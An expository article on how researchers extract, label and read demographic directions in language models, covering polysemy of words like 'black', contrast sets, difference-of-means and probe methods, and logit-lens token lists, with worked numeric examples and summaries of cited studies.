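# Polysemy in Interpreting Demographic Directions in Language Models

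## What a demographic direction is and how its label can mislead

A demographic direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers extract from a language model and take to represent a social group or an attribute such as race or gender. They choose its label, such as "Black" or "female", and use the direction to measure how strongly the model's internal state for a text relates to the group, or to change that state. Interpreting a direction means finding out what it responds to and whether the label fits.

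*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) includes a vector whose label is doubtful. Hu and colleagues searched three open models for vectors related to race, and their list for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has one vector under the heading "Black/AA" (Black or African American). Nearly all of the twenty words and word pieces that this vector promotes most are spellings of "black". The twenty include "blacklist", "blackout" and the name "Blackburn", none of which has anything to do with African Americans. The vector belongs to a single neuron, and Hu and colleagues picked it because it points roughly the same way as a direction from a classifier they had trained on clinical notes that state the patient's race. They kept a neuron only if the words it promotes fitted the group. A list full of "black" passes that check whether the vector concerns people, the colour or just the spelling.

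### From text to directions

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words such as "trib" in "tribal", or symbols. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, each token first receives a vector from a table, the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced, every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. The state of the stream after the last layer L is therefore

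x_L = x_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L),

where x_0 is the token's starting vector. The sum has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons, and each adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The "Black/AA" vector is one of these fixed vectors.

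To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final state by an output matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the product of the final state and that token's column (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The same matrix can multiply any vector of the same length as the final state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, applies this multiplication to the states of intermediate layers under the name logit lens. Hu and colleagues applied it to single neurons and obtained "blacklist" and "blackout".

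The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Its best-known example comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector for gender separated both pairs. If a concept has a direction, the dot product of an activation with that direction (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how much of the concept the activation contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Two research groups reported a linear representation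 of "gender", but one had tested whether "king" turns into "queen" and the other had studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse, so the two representations may have little in common.

The same survey describes an experiment in which the researchers' first labels did not match what the model represented. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their colour.

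A small example with invented numbers shows how a label can be wrong. Suppose activations have only two entries. The group concept has the direction g = (1, 0), and the colour black has the direction c = (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about Black patients produces the activation 2g, and a sentence about a black car produces 2c. A researcher extracts the direction d = (0.8, 0.6), which lies between g and c, and labels it "Black".

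| | Vector | Dot product with g | Dot product with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about Black patients | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sentence about a black car | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.92 |
| Output column for "black" | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Output column for "African" | (2, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Output column for "blackout" | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Along d, the sentence about the car scores higher than the sentence about patients, and "blackout" scores twice as high as "African". The researcher may well miss this, because "Black" tops the list of tokens and the sentence about patients scores far above zero. A comparison with texts that mention neither the group nor the colour would therefore seem to confirm the label.

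Even the true direction g gives the car a score of 1.2, because g and c overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this effect interference. In the simple models they review, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. When a model stores more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of these also picks up part of the others it overlaps with.

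### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Polysemy, in which one word has several meanings, is different from polysemanticity, in which one neuron or learned feature in a model responds to several unrelated things. The word "black", for example, is polysemous because it names both a colour and a group of people. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Its example of polysemy is "space", which can mean the place where astronauts walk or the gap between someone's teeth.

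The standard explanation of polysemanticity, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is the crowding just described, in which concepts share neurons because the model has too few dimensions for all of them. Shi and colleagues add that neurons can also have mixed responses without crowding, when directions are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons. One neuron that Hu and colleagues list under "Black/AA" is probably an example of polysemanticity. It comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, and favours "Kenya", "Cape" and the Chinese word for South Africa, together with "context" and "ctx", its abbreviation in computer code. No word means both "Kenya" and "context", so the mixture must come from the model rather than from an ambiguous word.

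Polysemy can be mistaken for polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about lenders and in texts about rivers, a standard count records two unrelated concepts in one neuron, although the neuron may respond only to the word. To measure how often this happens, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, paired sentences that used the same or a different word with the same or a different meaning, and compared the neuron activity at that word. In all nine models they tested, neuron activity overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning in different words. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic by a standard score had a word in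 common.

Ait Hou and Hwa also separated neurons that respond differently to a word's two senses from neurons that do not. A classifier using the sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 distinguished the senses 91% of the time. With the "sense-blind" neurons, accuracy fell to 42%, which is near chance, but a classifier could still identify the word itself about 85% of the time. Neurons can therefore carry substantial information about which word is present and almost none about what it means in that context. We don't know how large this effect is for group names, because the study tested nouns and verbs rather than colour adjectives. It also used words whose two senses are very different, whereas the group sense of "black" developed from the colour sense.

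Readers can also make the opposite mistake of blaming an ambiguous word for a mixture that arose in the model. Spelling gives a first hint about the source. An ambiguous word could explain a direction that mixes "blackout" with "black", since they share a string of letters, but it is less likely to explain one that mixes "ctx" with "Kenya".

### Four things a labelled direction may carry

A direction labeled with a group's name may represent the concept of the group, another sense of the name, a proxy or stereotype, or tokens unrelated to the group. Directions often combine several of these, so in practice the question is usually how much of each a direction contains.

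Readers will take a demographic label to mean that the direction represents the concept of that group. A good candidate for such a direction is the "Asian" direction that Hu and colleagues obtained from Llama-3.1-8B using clinical notes that name the patient's race. It favours "Asian", "Asians", "Filipino" and "Vietnamese", the stem "asiat" that several European languages use, and the Chinese word for Asia. These tokens come from different scripts, so a common spelling cannot explain them. Some doubt remains because the Chinese word names the continent, and a direction for the place would favour much the same tokens.

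The vector whose list includes "blacklist" and "blackout" illustrates another sense of the group's name. The list also includes the Chinese character 黑, which shares no letters with "black", so the vector probably carries some meaning besides the spelling. The character doesn't identify which meaning, because it appears in the Chinese words for both the colour and Black people.

A proxy is something associated with a group but not identical to it, such as a country, a language or a name. Hu and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on notes where race can be inferred only indirectly, from the patient's language or country of origin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting "White" direction favours "Russia", "Kremlin", "Putin" and "Moscow" because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in these notes. Stereotypes and historical associations enter in a similar way,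 and one Qwen neuron under "Black/AA" favours "racism", "segregation" and "Harlem". A researcher can also build the proxy into the label before any model is involved. *Unequal Representations* (2020), a study of bias in word vectors, represented the concept "Black" with twelve words, eleven of which are places, including Jamaica, Haiti and Kenya. A direction computed from that list would be hard to distinguish from a direction for Africa and the Caribbean.

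Finally, the tokens may have no visible relation to the group. When Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements about minorities, the "Black" direction in Qwen2.5-7B favoured programming fragments such as "setError" and "SingleOrDefault", the surname "Rudd" and the Chinese word for steps. These tokens are listed only in the paper's appendix, not in its main results table. The classifier as a whole still assigned about 75% of the statements to the right one of four groups. The direction may therefore separate texts about Black people from other texts in a way that the output matrix does not reveal, or it may rest on accidents of the training texts, and the token list is not enough to tell which.

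### What depends on the label

Auditors, and engineers who correct bias, assume that such labels are accurate. An auditor may measure activations along a "race" direction to check whether a model takes race into account, and an engineer may remove the direction to stop the model from doing so. Hu and colleagues cite several corrections that work on a model's internal states, including FairSteer (2025), which shifts activations while the model runs.

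In the invented example, an audit along d would find more "race" in the sentence about the car than in the one about the patients. Removing d from every activation would leave only 28% of the colour concept's length, but 60% of the group concept's. The correction would damage the wrong concept, yet it would look completely successful because a follow-up audit along d would find nothing left.

Evidence from real models supports this, though the effects vary in size. Ait Hou and Hwa edited facts tied to one sense of a word and measured how much the other sense changed. Edits limited to sense-selective neurons were only slightly more selective than ordinary edits (0.540 against 0.519 on their score). Hu and colleagues found a larger effect with proxies. They asked models to infer a patient's race from notes that mention only a language or a country, and Llama-3.1-8B classed 395 of 537 White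 patients as Asian. They then reversed the effect of selected neurons on the misclassified cases. Although both sets of neurons had the same group labels, reversing those found through explicit race terms eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models, while reversing those found through languages and countries left part of the error.

Researchers who count words in text had encountered this ambiguity earlier. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) documented a large collection of training text by counting which words share a sentence with terms for gender, religion and race. For gender they could use "he" and "she". Because "black" and "white" often do not indicate race, they counted phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" instead of the bare words.

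The phrases solved that problem, but the words most strongly tied to "black" were now "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary", and the average sentiment of the surrounding words was negative for every racial group. Gao and colleagues suspected that the phrases were responsible, since news reports often use them to describe suspects. Choosing a phrase that specifies the sense of a word also selects the kind of text in which people use that phrase, and anyone who gathers example texts for a demographic direction faces the same trade-off.

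## Choosing the example texts and computing the direction

To compute a demographic direction, researchers first need a contrast set, which consists of two or more collections of texts whose activations they will compare. Ideally, the collections would differ only in the social group they convey, but texts convey a group through words that also have other meanings and associations. Any consistent difference between the collections can become part of the direction.

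### Types of contrast set

The most direct approach is to name the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put notes such as "User is a Black male" before requests for advice. The rest of the text can stay identical, which removes differences in topic. But the labels still differ in spelling, frequency and other senses, so a direction computed from "a Black man" and "a white man" may partly separate the colours black and white. Explicit labels may also evoke stereotypes more strongly than indirect cues, as *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests, because training texts tie them more directly to generalisations about groups.

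Using names in the example texts avoids the ambiguous group label. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 320 American first names that earlier researchers compiled from voter registration and mortgage records, with 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It treats the group labels as shorthand for what a name signals, since a name does not establish anyone's race. Names also differ in how common they are, which generation they suggest and how many tokens they take up. Some are also ordinary words, so replacing one ambiguous label with names may introduce several other ambiguous words. For one test in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used name lists that include "Ebony" and "Precious" for Black women, "Hunter" and "Rusty" for white men, and "German" for Hispanic men.

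Dialect can signal race in a text that never mentions it. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts from Standard American English into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. The two versions share a topic but differ in grammar and often in spelling and formality. Dialect matches race only loosely, because many Black Americans do not speak African American Vernacular English and some of its speakers are not Black. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets a marked dialect against the standard language, which people of every race write.

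Stereotyped sentences describe people through traits associated with a group. For gender, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) used sentences written by ChatGPT and replaced the explicitly gendered words in half of them with neutral ones. Without those words, sentences about different groups differ mainly in the traits they mention, so a direction computed from them carries the stereotype by design.

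Finally, researchers can use texts by or about people whose race is on record, like the clinical notes in the study by Hu and colleagues. Such texts are more natural, but topic, place and circumstances vary with the group. For instance, Tonneau and colleagues used earlier chatbot conversations as a cue, and one example for a Black male user is a question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power. They limited this problem in one of their two sources of conversations by comparing people who started from the same opening prompt.

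These sets also differ in who belongs to the demographic group. In dialect texts it is the speaker, while in clinical notes and most stereotyped sentences it is someone the text describes. A model could represent "the writer is Black" and "the patient is Black" differently, so a direction computed from one kind of text needs testing before it is applied to the other.

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different demographic cues are interchangeable. They asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice in 14.8 million prompts and measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each prompt. Two lists of Black names with almost no names in common produced nearly identical patterns of shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and averaged 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The type of cue mattered more than the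 group. Shifts for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same group under different cues. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, whether Black users appeared to get more or less favourable answers depended on the cue.

These correlations describe answers, not activations, and subtracting one group's activations from another's removes any effect a cue has on both groups. But if the shared effect is large and the group difference is small, a slight mismatch between two lists of names could account for much of the difference that remains after subtraction.

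### Difference of means

The most common way to turn a contrast set into a direction is to subtract averages. If h(x) is the activation for text x at a chosen layer and token position, and groups A and B contain n_A and n_B texts, the direction is

d = (1/n_A) Σ_{x in A} h(x) − (1/n_B) Σ_{x in B} h(x).

When every text in A has a partner in B on the same topic, the topic contributes about equally to both averages and mostly cancels. Differences that appear in every pair, such as a label's spelling or a dialect's informality, remain in full.

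Token position also affects what the direction represents. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged over all tokens in synthetic descriptions of decisions such as hiring. The descriptions signalled race and gender through names, pronouns or explicit labels. This average includes the activations at the name or label itself, where information about spelling is likely to be strong. Cyberey and colleagues (2025) asked the model to state the gender in a sentence, supplied the start of its answer ("The gender described is"), and used only the last token. The model is about to write a gender word at that point, so the direction may largely represent which word comes next.

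Karvonen and Marks also divided each entry of the mean difference by that entry's standard deviation. This gives more weight to entries that vary little, and generally produces a somewhat different direction from the plain difference of means. When they neutralised their directions in models that were screening real résumés, differences in interview rates between groups typically fell below 1%, even when the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard University or Georgetown. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus, but they point out that the race direction came from unrelated texts and still reduced the bias. That is good evidence that the direction captures something the different cues for race share, though this could still include stereotypes.

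### A race vector computed from dialect

For their 2026 audit, Cyberey and colleagues built a "race" vector from texts that need not mention race. They used two collections of paired texts in African American and mainstream English. One pairs tweets in African American English with mainstream versions written by human translators. The other pairs chatbot instructions with machine translations into African American English. Both collections are in the first person.

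They did not simply subtract the average for one dialect from the average for the other. Their method, the weighted mean difference, lets the model's own predictions sort the texts. For each prompt x it computes a score

s_x = P_x(A) − P_x(B),

where P_x(A) is the total probability that the model gives to next tokens associated with concept A, here Black, and P_x(B) is the same for white. Texts with scores above a small threshold go into group A, those below its negative go into group B, and the rest count as neutral. The 2025 paper, which introduced the method for gender, used a threshold of 0.05. The method then subtracts the average neutral activation h̄_o from each activation and takes an average weighted by the scores:

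v_A = Σ_{x in A} s_x (h(x) − h̄_o) / Σ_{x in A} s_x.

It computes v_B in the same way, scales both vectors to length 1, and subtracts v_B from v_A, which gives one candidate vector per layer. It then uses a separate set of texts to choose the layer where the sign of the projection (the text's position along the vector) best matches the sign of the score. In the 2025 gender experiments, the projections tracked the model's answers more closely than those of an ordinary difference of means, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations measure agreement with the model's answers, which may themselves rest on a stereotype.

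Cyberey and colleagues first removed each activation's component along the vector. They then added the vector back with a coefficient between −1 (white) and 1 (Black) and measured how the model's decision changed. The bias score is the slope of the decision against the coefficient. In one task, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on something the defendant had said in one of the two dialects. The table shows the results for conviction rates, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants. The first two columns of numbers are percentage-point differences between groups when the researchers changed the text, and the next two are slopes from the vectors, so their signs are easier to compare than their sizes.

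| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Dialect vector | Second vector | Cosine between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 | 0.84 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 | 0.58 |

Cyberey and colleagues checked the race vector mainly against the "second vector", which they computed from a dataset in which people wrote one text as themselves and another from the perspective of a different race. The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so values of 0.58 to 0.84 are substantial and make it unlikely that the dialect vector represents only the grammar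 of African American English. Both vectors also gave the same sign for conviction in all four models.

The agreement was weaker in a college admissions task, where most effects were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dialect vector gave a slope of −0.15 and the second vector gave 0.25. For Ministral-8B, both vectors indicated a bias against Black applicants (−1.31 and −1.05), whereas stating the applicant's race in the text raised acceptance of Black applicants by 1.98 points relative to white ones. Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering affected other parts of the decision. Grades accounted for 41% of the variance in Llama's admissions decisions without steering and 38–39% with the race vectors. The model therefore relied on grades about as much as before, but the same might be true when steering with a vector for informal writing.

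The conviction results are harder to interpret because stating the defendant's race had the opposite effect from the vectors in every model. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the conflict between their two text-based tests to the fact that the models often assign a dialect text to a different race from its label. Training to avoid open discrimination may also make the models lenient when race is explicit, and the vectors may bypass that training. Or the vectors may contain something besides race that makes a defendant look guilty.

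Several things could play that role. The tweets are probably less formal than their translations, and a model may associate informal speech with youth, poverty or a lack of education. Sorting texts by the model's guess also weakens the control for topic that the pairs provide. If the model guesses "Black" for both versions of a tweet about basketball, both go into the same group and the topic no longer cancels. The vector is then closer to "texts that the model attributes to Black speakers" than to "texts in African American English", and it can include any topic that led the model to its guess. Finally, the method scores texts by the probability of answer words. If these include "black" and "white", the vector may partly represent the words themselves, including their colour senses. The second vector doesn't rule this out, because the same scoring method produced it.

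### Why probe weights differ from the activation pattern

Many researchers train a linear probe instead of subtracting means. For two groups, the probe computes

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x) + b))),

which is its estimate of the probability that text x belongs to group A. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Researchers then often treat w as the direction for the group.

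But w describes how to detect the group, not how the group changes the activations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) is the classic statement of this difference. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who took the size of each weight as the strength of the signal at that sensor would conclude that the signal is equally strong at both, although it is absent from the second.

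The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose activations have two entries, and that texts about group A exceed texts about group B by 1 in the first entry, on average, and do not differ in the second. The mean difference is Δ = (1, 0). Within each group, both entries also rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to how formal the text is. The covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary and how much they vary together, is

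Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. The determinant of Σ is 1.1² − 1² = 0.21, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ = (1/0.21) · [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] · (1, 0) = (1/0.21) · (1.1, −1).

The probe puts almost as much weight on the second entry as on the first, even though the group never affects the second. It uses the second entry to estimate how formal the text is and subtracts that estimate from the first. With equally large groups, the first entry alone would classify 68% of texts correctly, while the weighted combination classifies 87%. Multiplying w by the output matrix to see which tokens it favours would show tokens related to formality mixed in with those for the group.

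Multiplying the weights by the covariance undoes this:

Σ · (1.1, −1) = (1.1 · 1.1 − 1 · 1, 1 · 1.1 − 1.1 · 1) = (0.21, 0) ∝ (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. Their general formula for a single probe is a = Cov(h) w / Var(w·h), where Cov(h) is the covariance over all texts rather than within each group. The formula gives the same direction in this example, because including the difference between the groups only adds a multiple of Δ. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that, for two groups, fitting the activations to the labels also gives the difference of means.

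The gap between a probe's weights and its activation pattern can be large in real language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether inserting an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without such reasoning would lead to the right answer. The median cosine between probe weights and activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, while the pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector (0.99). The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Among five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping sets of questions, the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. The study did not concern demographics,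 but the same mathematics applies to a probe for race.

The correction is limited because, as *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out, the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes that make the same predictions from different parts of the activation will therefore have the same pattern, so the pattern shows what varies with the probe's output, not what the probe uses. The correction also cannot fix a poor contrast set. If the texts about one group are less formal on average, that difference is part of Δ and remains after the multiplication.

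### One column of a probe with several groups

A probe for more than two groups usually has one column of weights, w_k, for each group k. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j).

The "Black" column by itself does not reliably give the direction for Black people. If we add the same vector v to every column, the numerator exp(w_k·h + b_k) and every term in the denominator are multiplied by exp(v·h). This factor cancels, so every probability stays the same for every text. The data therefore cannot determine v, and a single column can contain an arbitrary vector unrelated to its group.

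For example, a probe with columns (1, 0) for Black and (−1, 0) for White makes the same predictions as one with columns (1, 5) and (−1, 5). In the second probe, the "Black" column points almost entirely along the second entry, which doesn't help distinguish the groups. Subtracting the average of all columns from each one corrects this by turning (1, 5) back into (1, 0). Subtracting the White column from the Black column also works, since it gives (2, 0) for both probes.

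Penalising the squared size of all the weights also makes the columns average to zero once training has fully converged. Without a penalty, a shared vector can remain from the random initial weights. Such a vector is one possible cause to check when a column gives high scores to strange tokens, like the programming fragments that Hu and colleagues found for "Black" in Qwen2.5-7B. If the same fragments also appear for the other groups and disappear after centring, they came from a shared vector. Even a centred column is relative to the other groups in the probe, so the "Black" column in a probe with White and Asian texts will differ from the one in a probe that also includes Hispanic texts.

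### Practical choices

Computing the direction from several contrast sets helps, preferably sets with different weaknesses. Explicit labels bring in colour senses and names bring in differences in frequency, but each problem is unlikely to appear in the other set. If four directions each consist of a shared group component and an unrelated component of equal length, any two of them will have a cosine of 0.5, and each will have a cosine of 0.71 with the group component. Their average will have a cosine of 0.89 with the group component, because the unrelated parts shrink when averaged. Averaging does not remove anything that all the sets share, such as a stereotype or an answer word in the prompt.

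Researchers should keep some word forms out of the computation and use them only for testing. For example, they might compute the direction from "Black woman" and "white woman", then test it on "African American" and "Caucasian", which contain no colour words. If the direction separates the new forms, it can't depend only on the spelling of "black". When the example texts use names, the test should use new names, not just new sentences about the same people.

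The last precaution is to compute a placebo direction in the same way from texts that do not differ in demographic group. The simplest way is to shuffle the group labels at random and recompute the direction many times. This shows how long a direction can be by chance and how well it can separate the texts it was computed from. Both matter because activations have thousands of entries, while a contrast set may have only a few hundred texts. But shuffling does not reveal confounding, because it also breaks the link between the labels and things like topic.

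Mehrafarin and Konstas used a stricter control that can also be applied to demographic directions. Early positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so their probes might have been detecting only an activation's position. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, probes for Llama averaged 0.55 when trained on the shuffled labels and 0.84 when trained on the real ones, so position explained little of the result.

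For a race direction, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels within each topic or source. If 70% of the texts about sport are labeled "Black", 70% still are after shuffling, so a direction computed from the shuffled set can reflect the topic but not the group. For the dialect vector, a useful placebo would compare formal and informal texts by white writers. A high cosine similarity between the placebo vector and the "race" vector would suggest that much of the "race" vector reflects formality.

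## Reading a direction through the tokens it favours

A direction consists of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye, so researchers use vocabulary reading, the logit lens mentioned earlier, to convert them into a ranked list of tokens. They often accept or reject a label such as "Black" after looking at the first twenty tokens, but an accidental list can look like an informative one.

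### From a vector to a ranked list

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). They multiplied states from GPT-2's intermediate layers by its output matrix and found that many of them gave sensible guesses about the next token. The post also contains an early example of the method missing information. In a text that repeats the word "plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the repetition, but "plasma" reached the top of the list of predicted tokens only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have represented the word in a form that the list did not show.

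To read a direction, a researcher treats it as if it were a final state. The researcher passes it through the model's final normalization, multiplies the result by the output matrix, and sorts the tokens by score. The normalization is easy to overlook. For a direction d with n entries, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models would compute the score of token t as

s_t = Σ_i u_{t,i} · γ_i · d_i / r, with r = √((1/n) Σ_i d_i²),

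where u_t is the token's column in the output matrix and γ_i is a weight that the model learned for entry i. Dividing by r multiplies every score by the same factor, so it does not affect the order. The weights γ_i can change the order because they stretch some entries and shrink others. The table shows this for the invented direction d = (0.8, 0.6) from the first section, which mixed the group with the colour. It leaves out the division by r.

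| Token | Output column | No weights | Weights (0.5, 1.5) | Weights (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| "African" | (2, −1) | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| "blackout" | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The token "blackout" can come first or last in the list, depending on the normalization weights. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) include these weights. In their study of race, Hu and colleagues give a formula that multiplies by the output matrix alone, which is appropriate for their probes if these read states after the normalization. Single neurons add their vectors to the residual stream before the normalization, so leaving out the weights can reorder their lists.

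Normalization also discards length. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that normalized vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have an average length of about 18.8 on four datasets. For a difference of means, the original length shows how far apart the two groups of texts are. After normalization, groups that barely differ produce scores as high as groups that differ a lot, so the length is worth recording before normalizing.

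The ranked list also depends on how researchers computed the direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares several methods on the concept of date-related programming in the model Qwen3-8B. The top tokens for the difference of means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the paper's own method gave "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime". Here, the code fragments correctly matched the concept. The paper adds that such lists are "not a direct measurement of token-probability changes during generation". Adding a direction to a real state changes the length that the normalization divides by, and if researchers add it at an earlier layer, the remaining layers also transform it.

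### Every direction has a top twenty

Sorting tokens by their score on a direction always produces a top twenty, even if the direction is pure noise. Suppose the scores of 128,000 tokens (roughly the vocabulary of Llama 3.1) on such a direction follow a normal distribution. The highest score will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average and the twentieth about 3.6, so the top tokens will stand out clearly from the rest by chance alone.

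A direction can also favour a word that isn't among its top twenty tokens. If "black" scores 3 standard deviations above the average, that is good evidence of a connection, because a random direction would score that word so high only about once in 740 tries. But about 170 other tokens would score at least as high by chance, so "black" would be far outside the top twenty.

Tokens whose output columns have large norms tend to get extreme scores for many directions. Tokens with similar columns get similar scores, so a list with "black", "Black", "_black" and "/black" contains one piece of evidence rather than four. For the same reason, a random direction can produce a list that looks coherent.

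A better test is to choose the words before seeing the list, then report their scores and their ranks in the whole vocabulary. The same figures for placebo directions show what to expect by chance. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* similarly measures how closely its directions align with the output columns of tool names and compares the result with random vectors, whose cosine averaged 0.013.

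Combining layers can also reduce noise. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) computed directions that separate AI-generated from human-written text at every layer of four models. They warn that a token that appears at only one layer is probably an artefact. Their main model was GPT-Neo, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found readings of its intermediate states unreliable. When they pooled the top eight tokens from each layer in the last third of each model, "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors" appeared on the AI side in all four models.

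Before pooling, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva converted all tokens to lower case and removed those in which fewer than half the characters were English letters. For a race direction, this would remove useful evidence. It would merge "Black" with "black", although many writers capitalise the word only when it refers to the group, and it would delete the Chinese tokens that help show whether the direction represents a meaning or an English spelling.

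### How Hu and colleagues read race directions

Hu and colleagues studied three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B from the United States, Mistral-7B from France and Qwen2.5-7B from China. They chose models from different countries because ideas about race differ between societies.

Their first dataset was the annotated part of ToxiGen, about 9,900 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. They dropped the non-racial groups, such as women and people with disabilities, and merged the rest into five: Asian, Black, Latino, Native American and Middle Eastern. The Middle Eastern group combines statements about Middle Eastern, Jewish and Muslim people, and there is no White group.

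The second dataset was C-REACT, which has 17,281 annotated sentences from clinical notes. Some mention race directly, as in "Pt is 42 yo AA female", where "AA" stands for African American. Others mention only a language or a country, for example by noting that a patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Hu and colleagues used three groups, White, Black and Asian, because the notes included only three Native American patients and no Pacific Islanders.

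For each model and dataset, the researchers averaged the final-layer residual stream over all tokens in a text and trained a linear probe to identify the racial group. They trained separate probes on direct and indirect mentions. They used each group's column of probe weights as its race direction and listed the twenty tokens that direction favours most. The table gives the probes' accuracy, followed by their macro-F1.

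| Model | ToxiGen, five groups | Direct mentions, three groups | Indirect mentions, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.98%, 0.77 | 93.98%, 0.85 | 80.46%, 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.20%, 0.74 | 90.66%, 0.70 | 75.86%, 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.88%, 0.74 | 90.36%, 0.79 | 81.61%, 0.79 |

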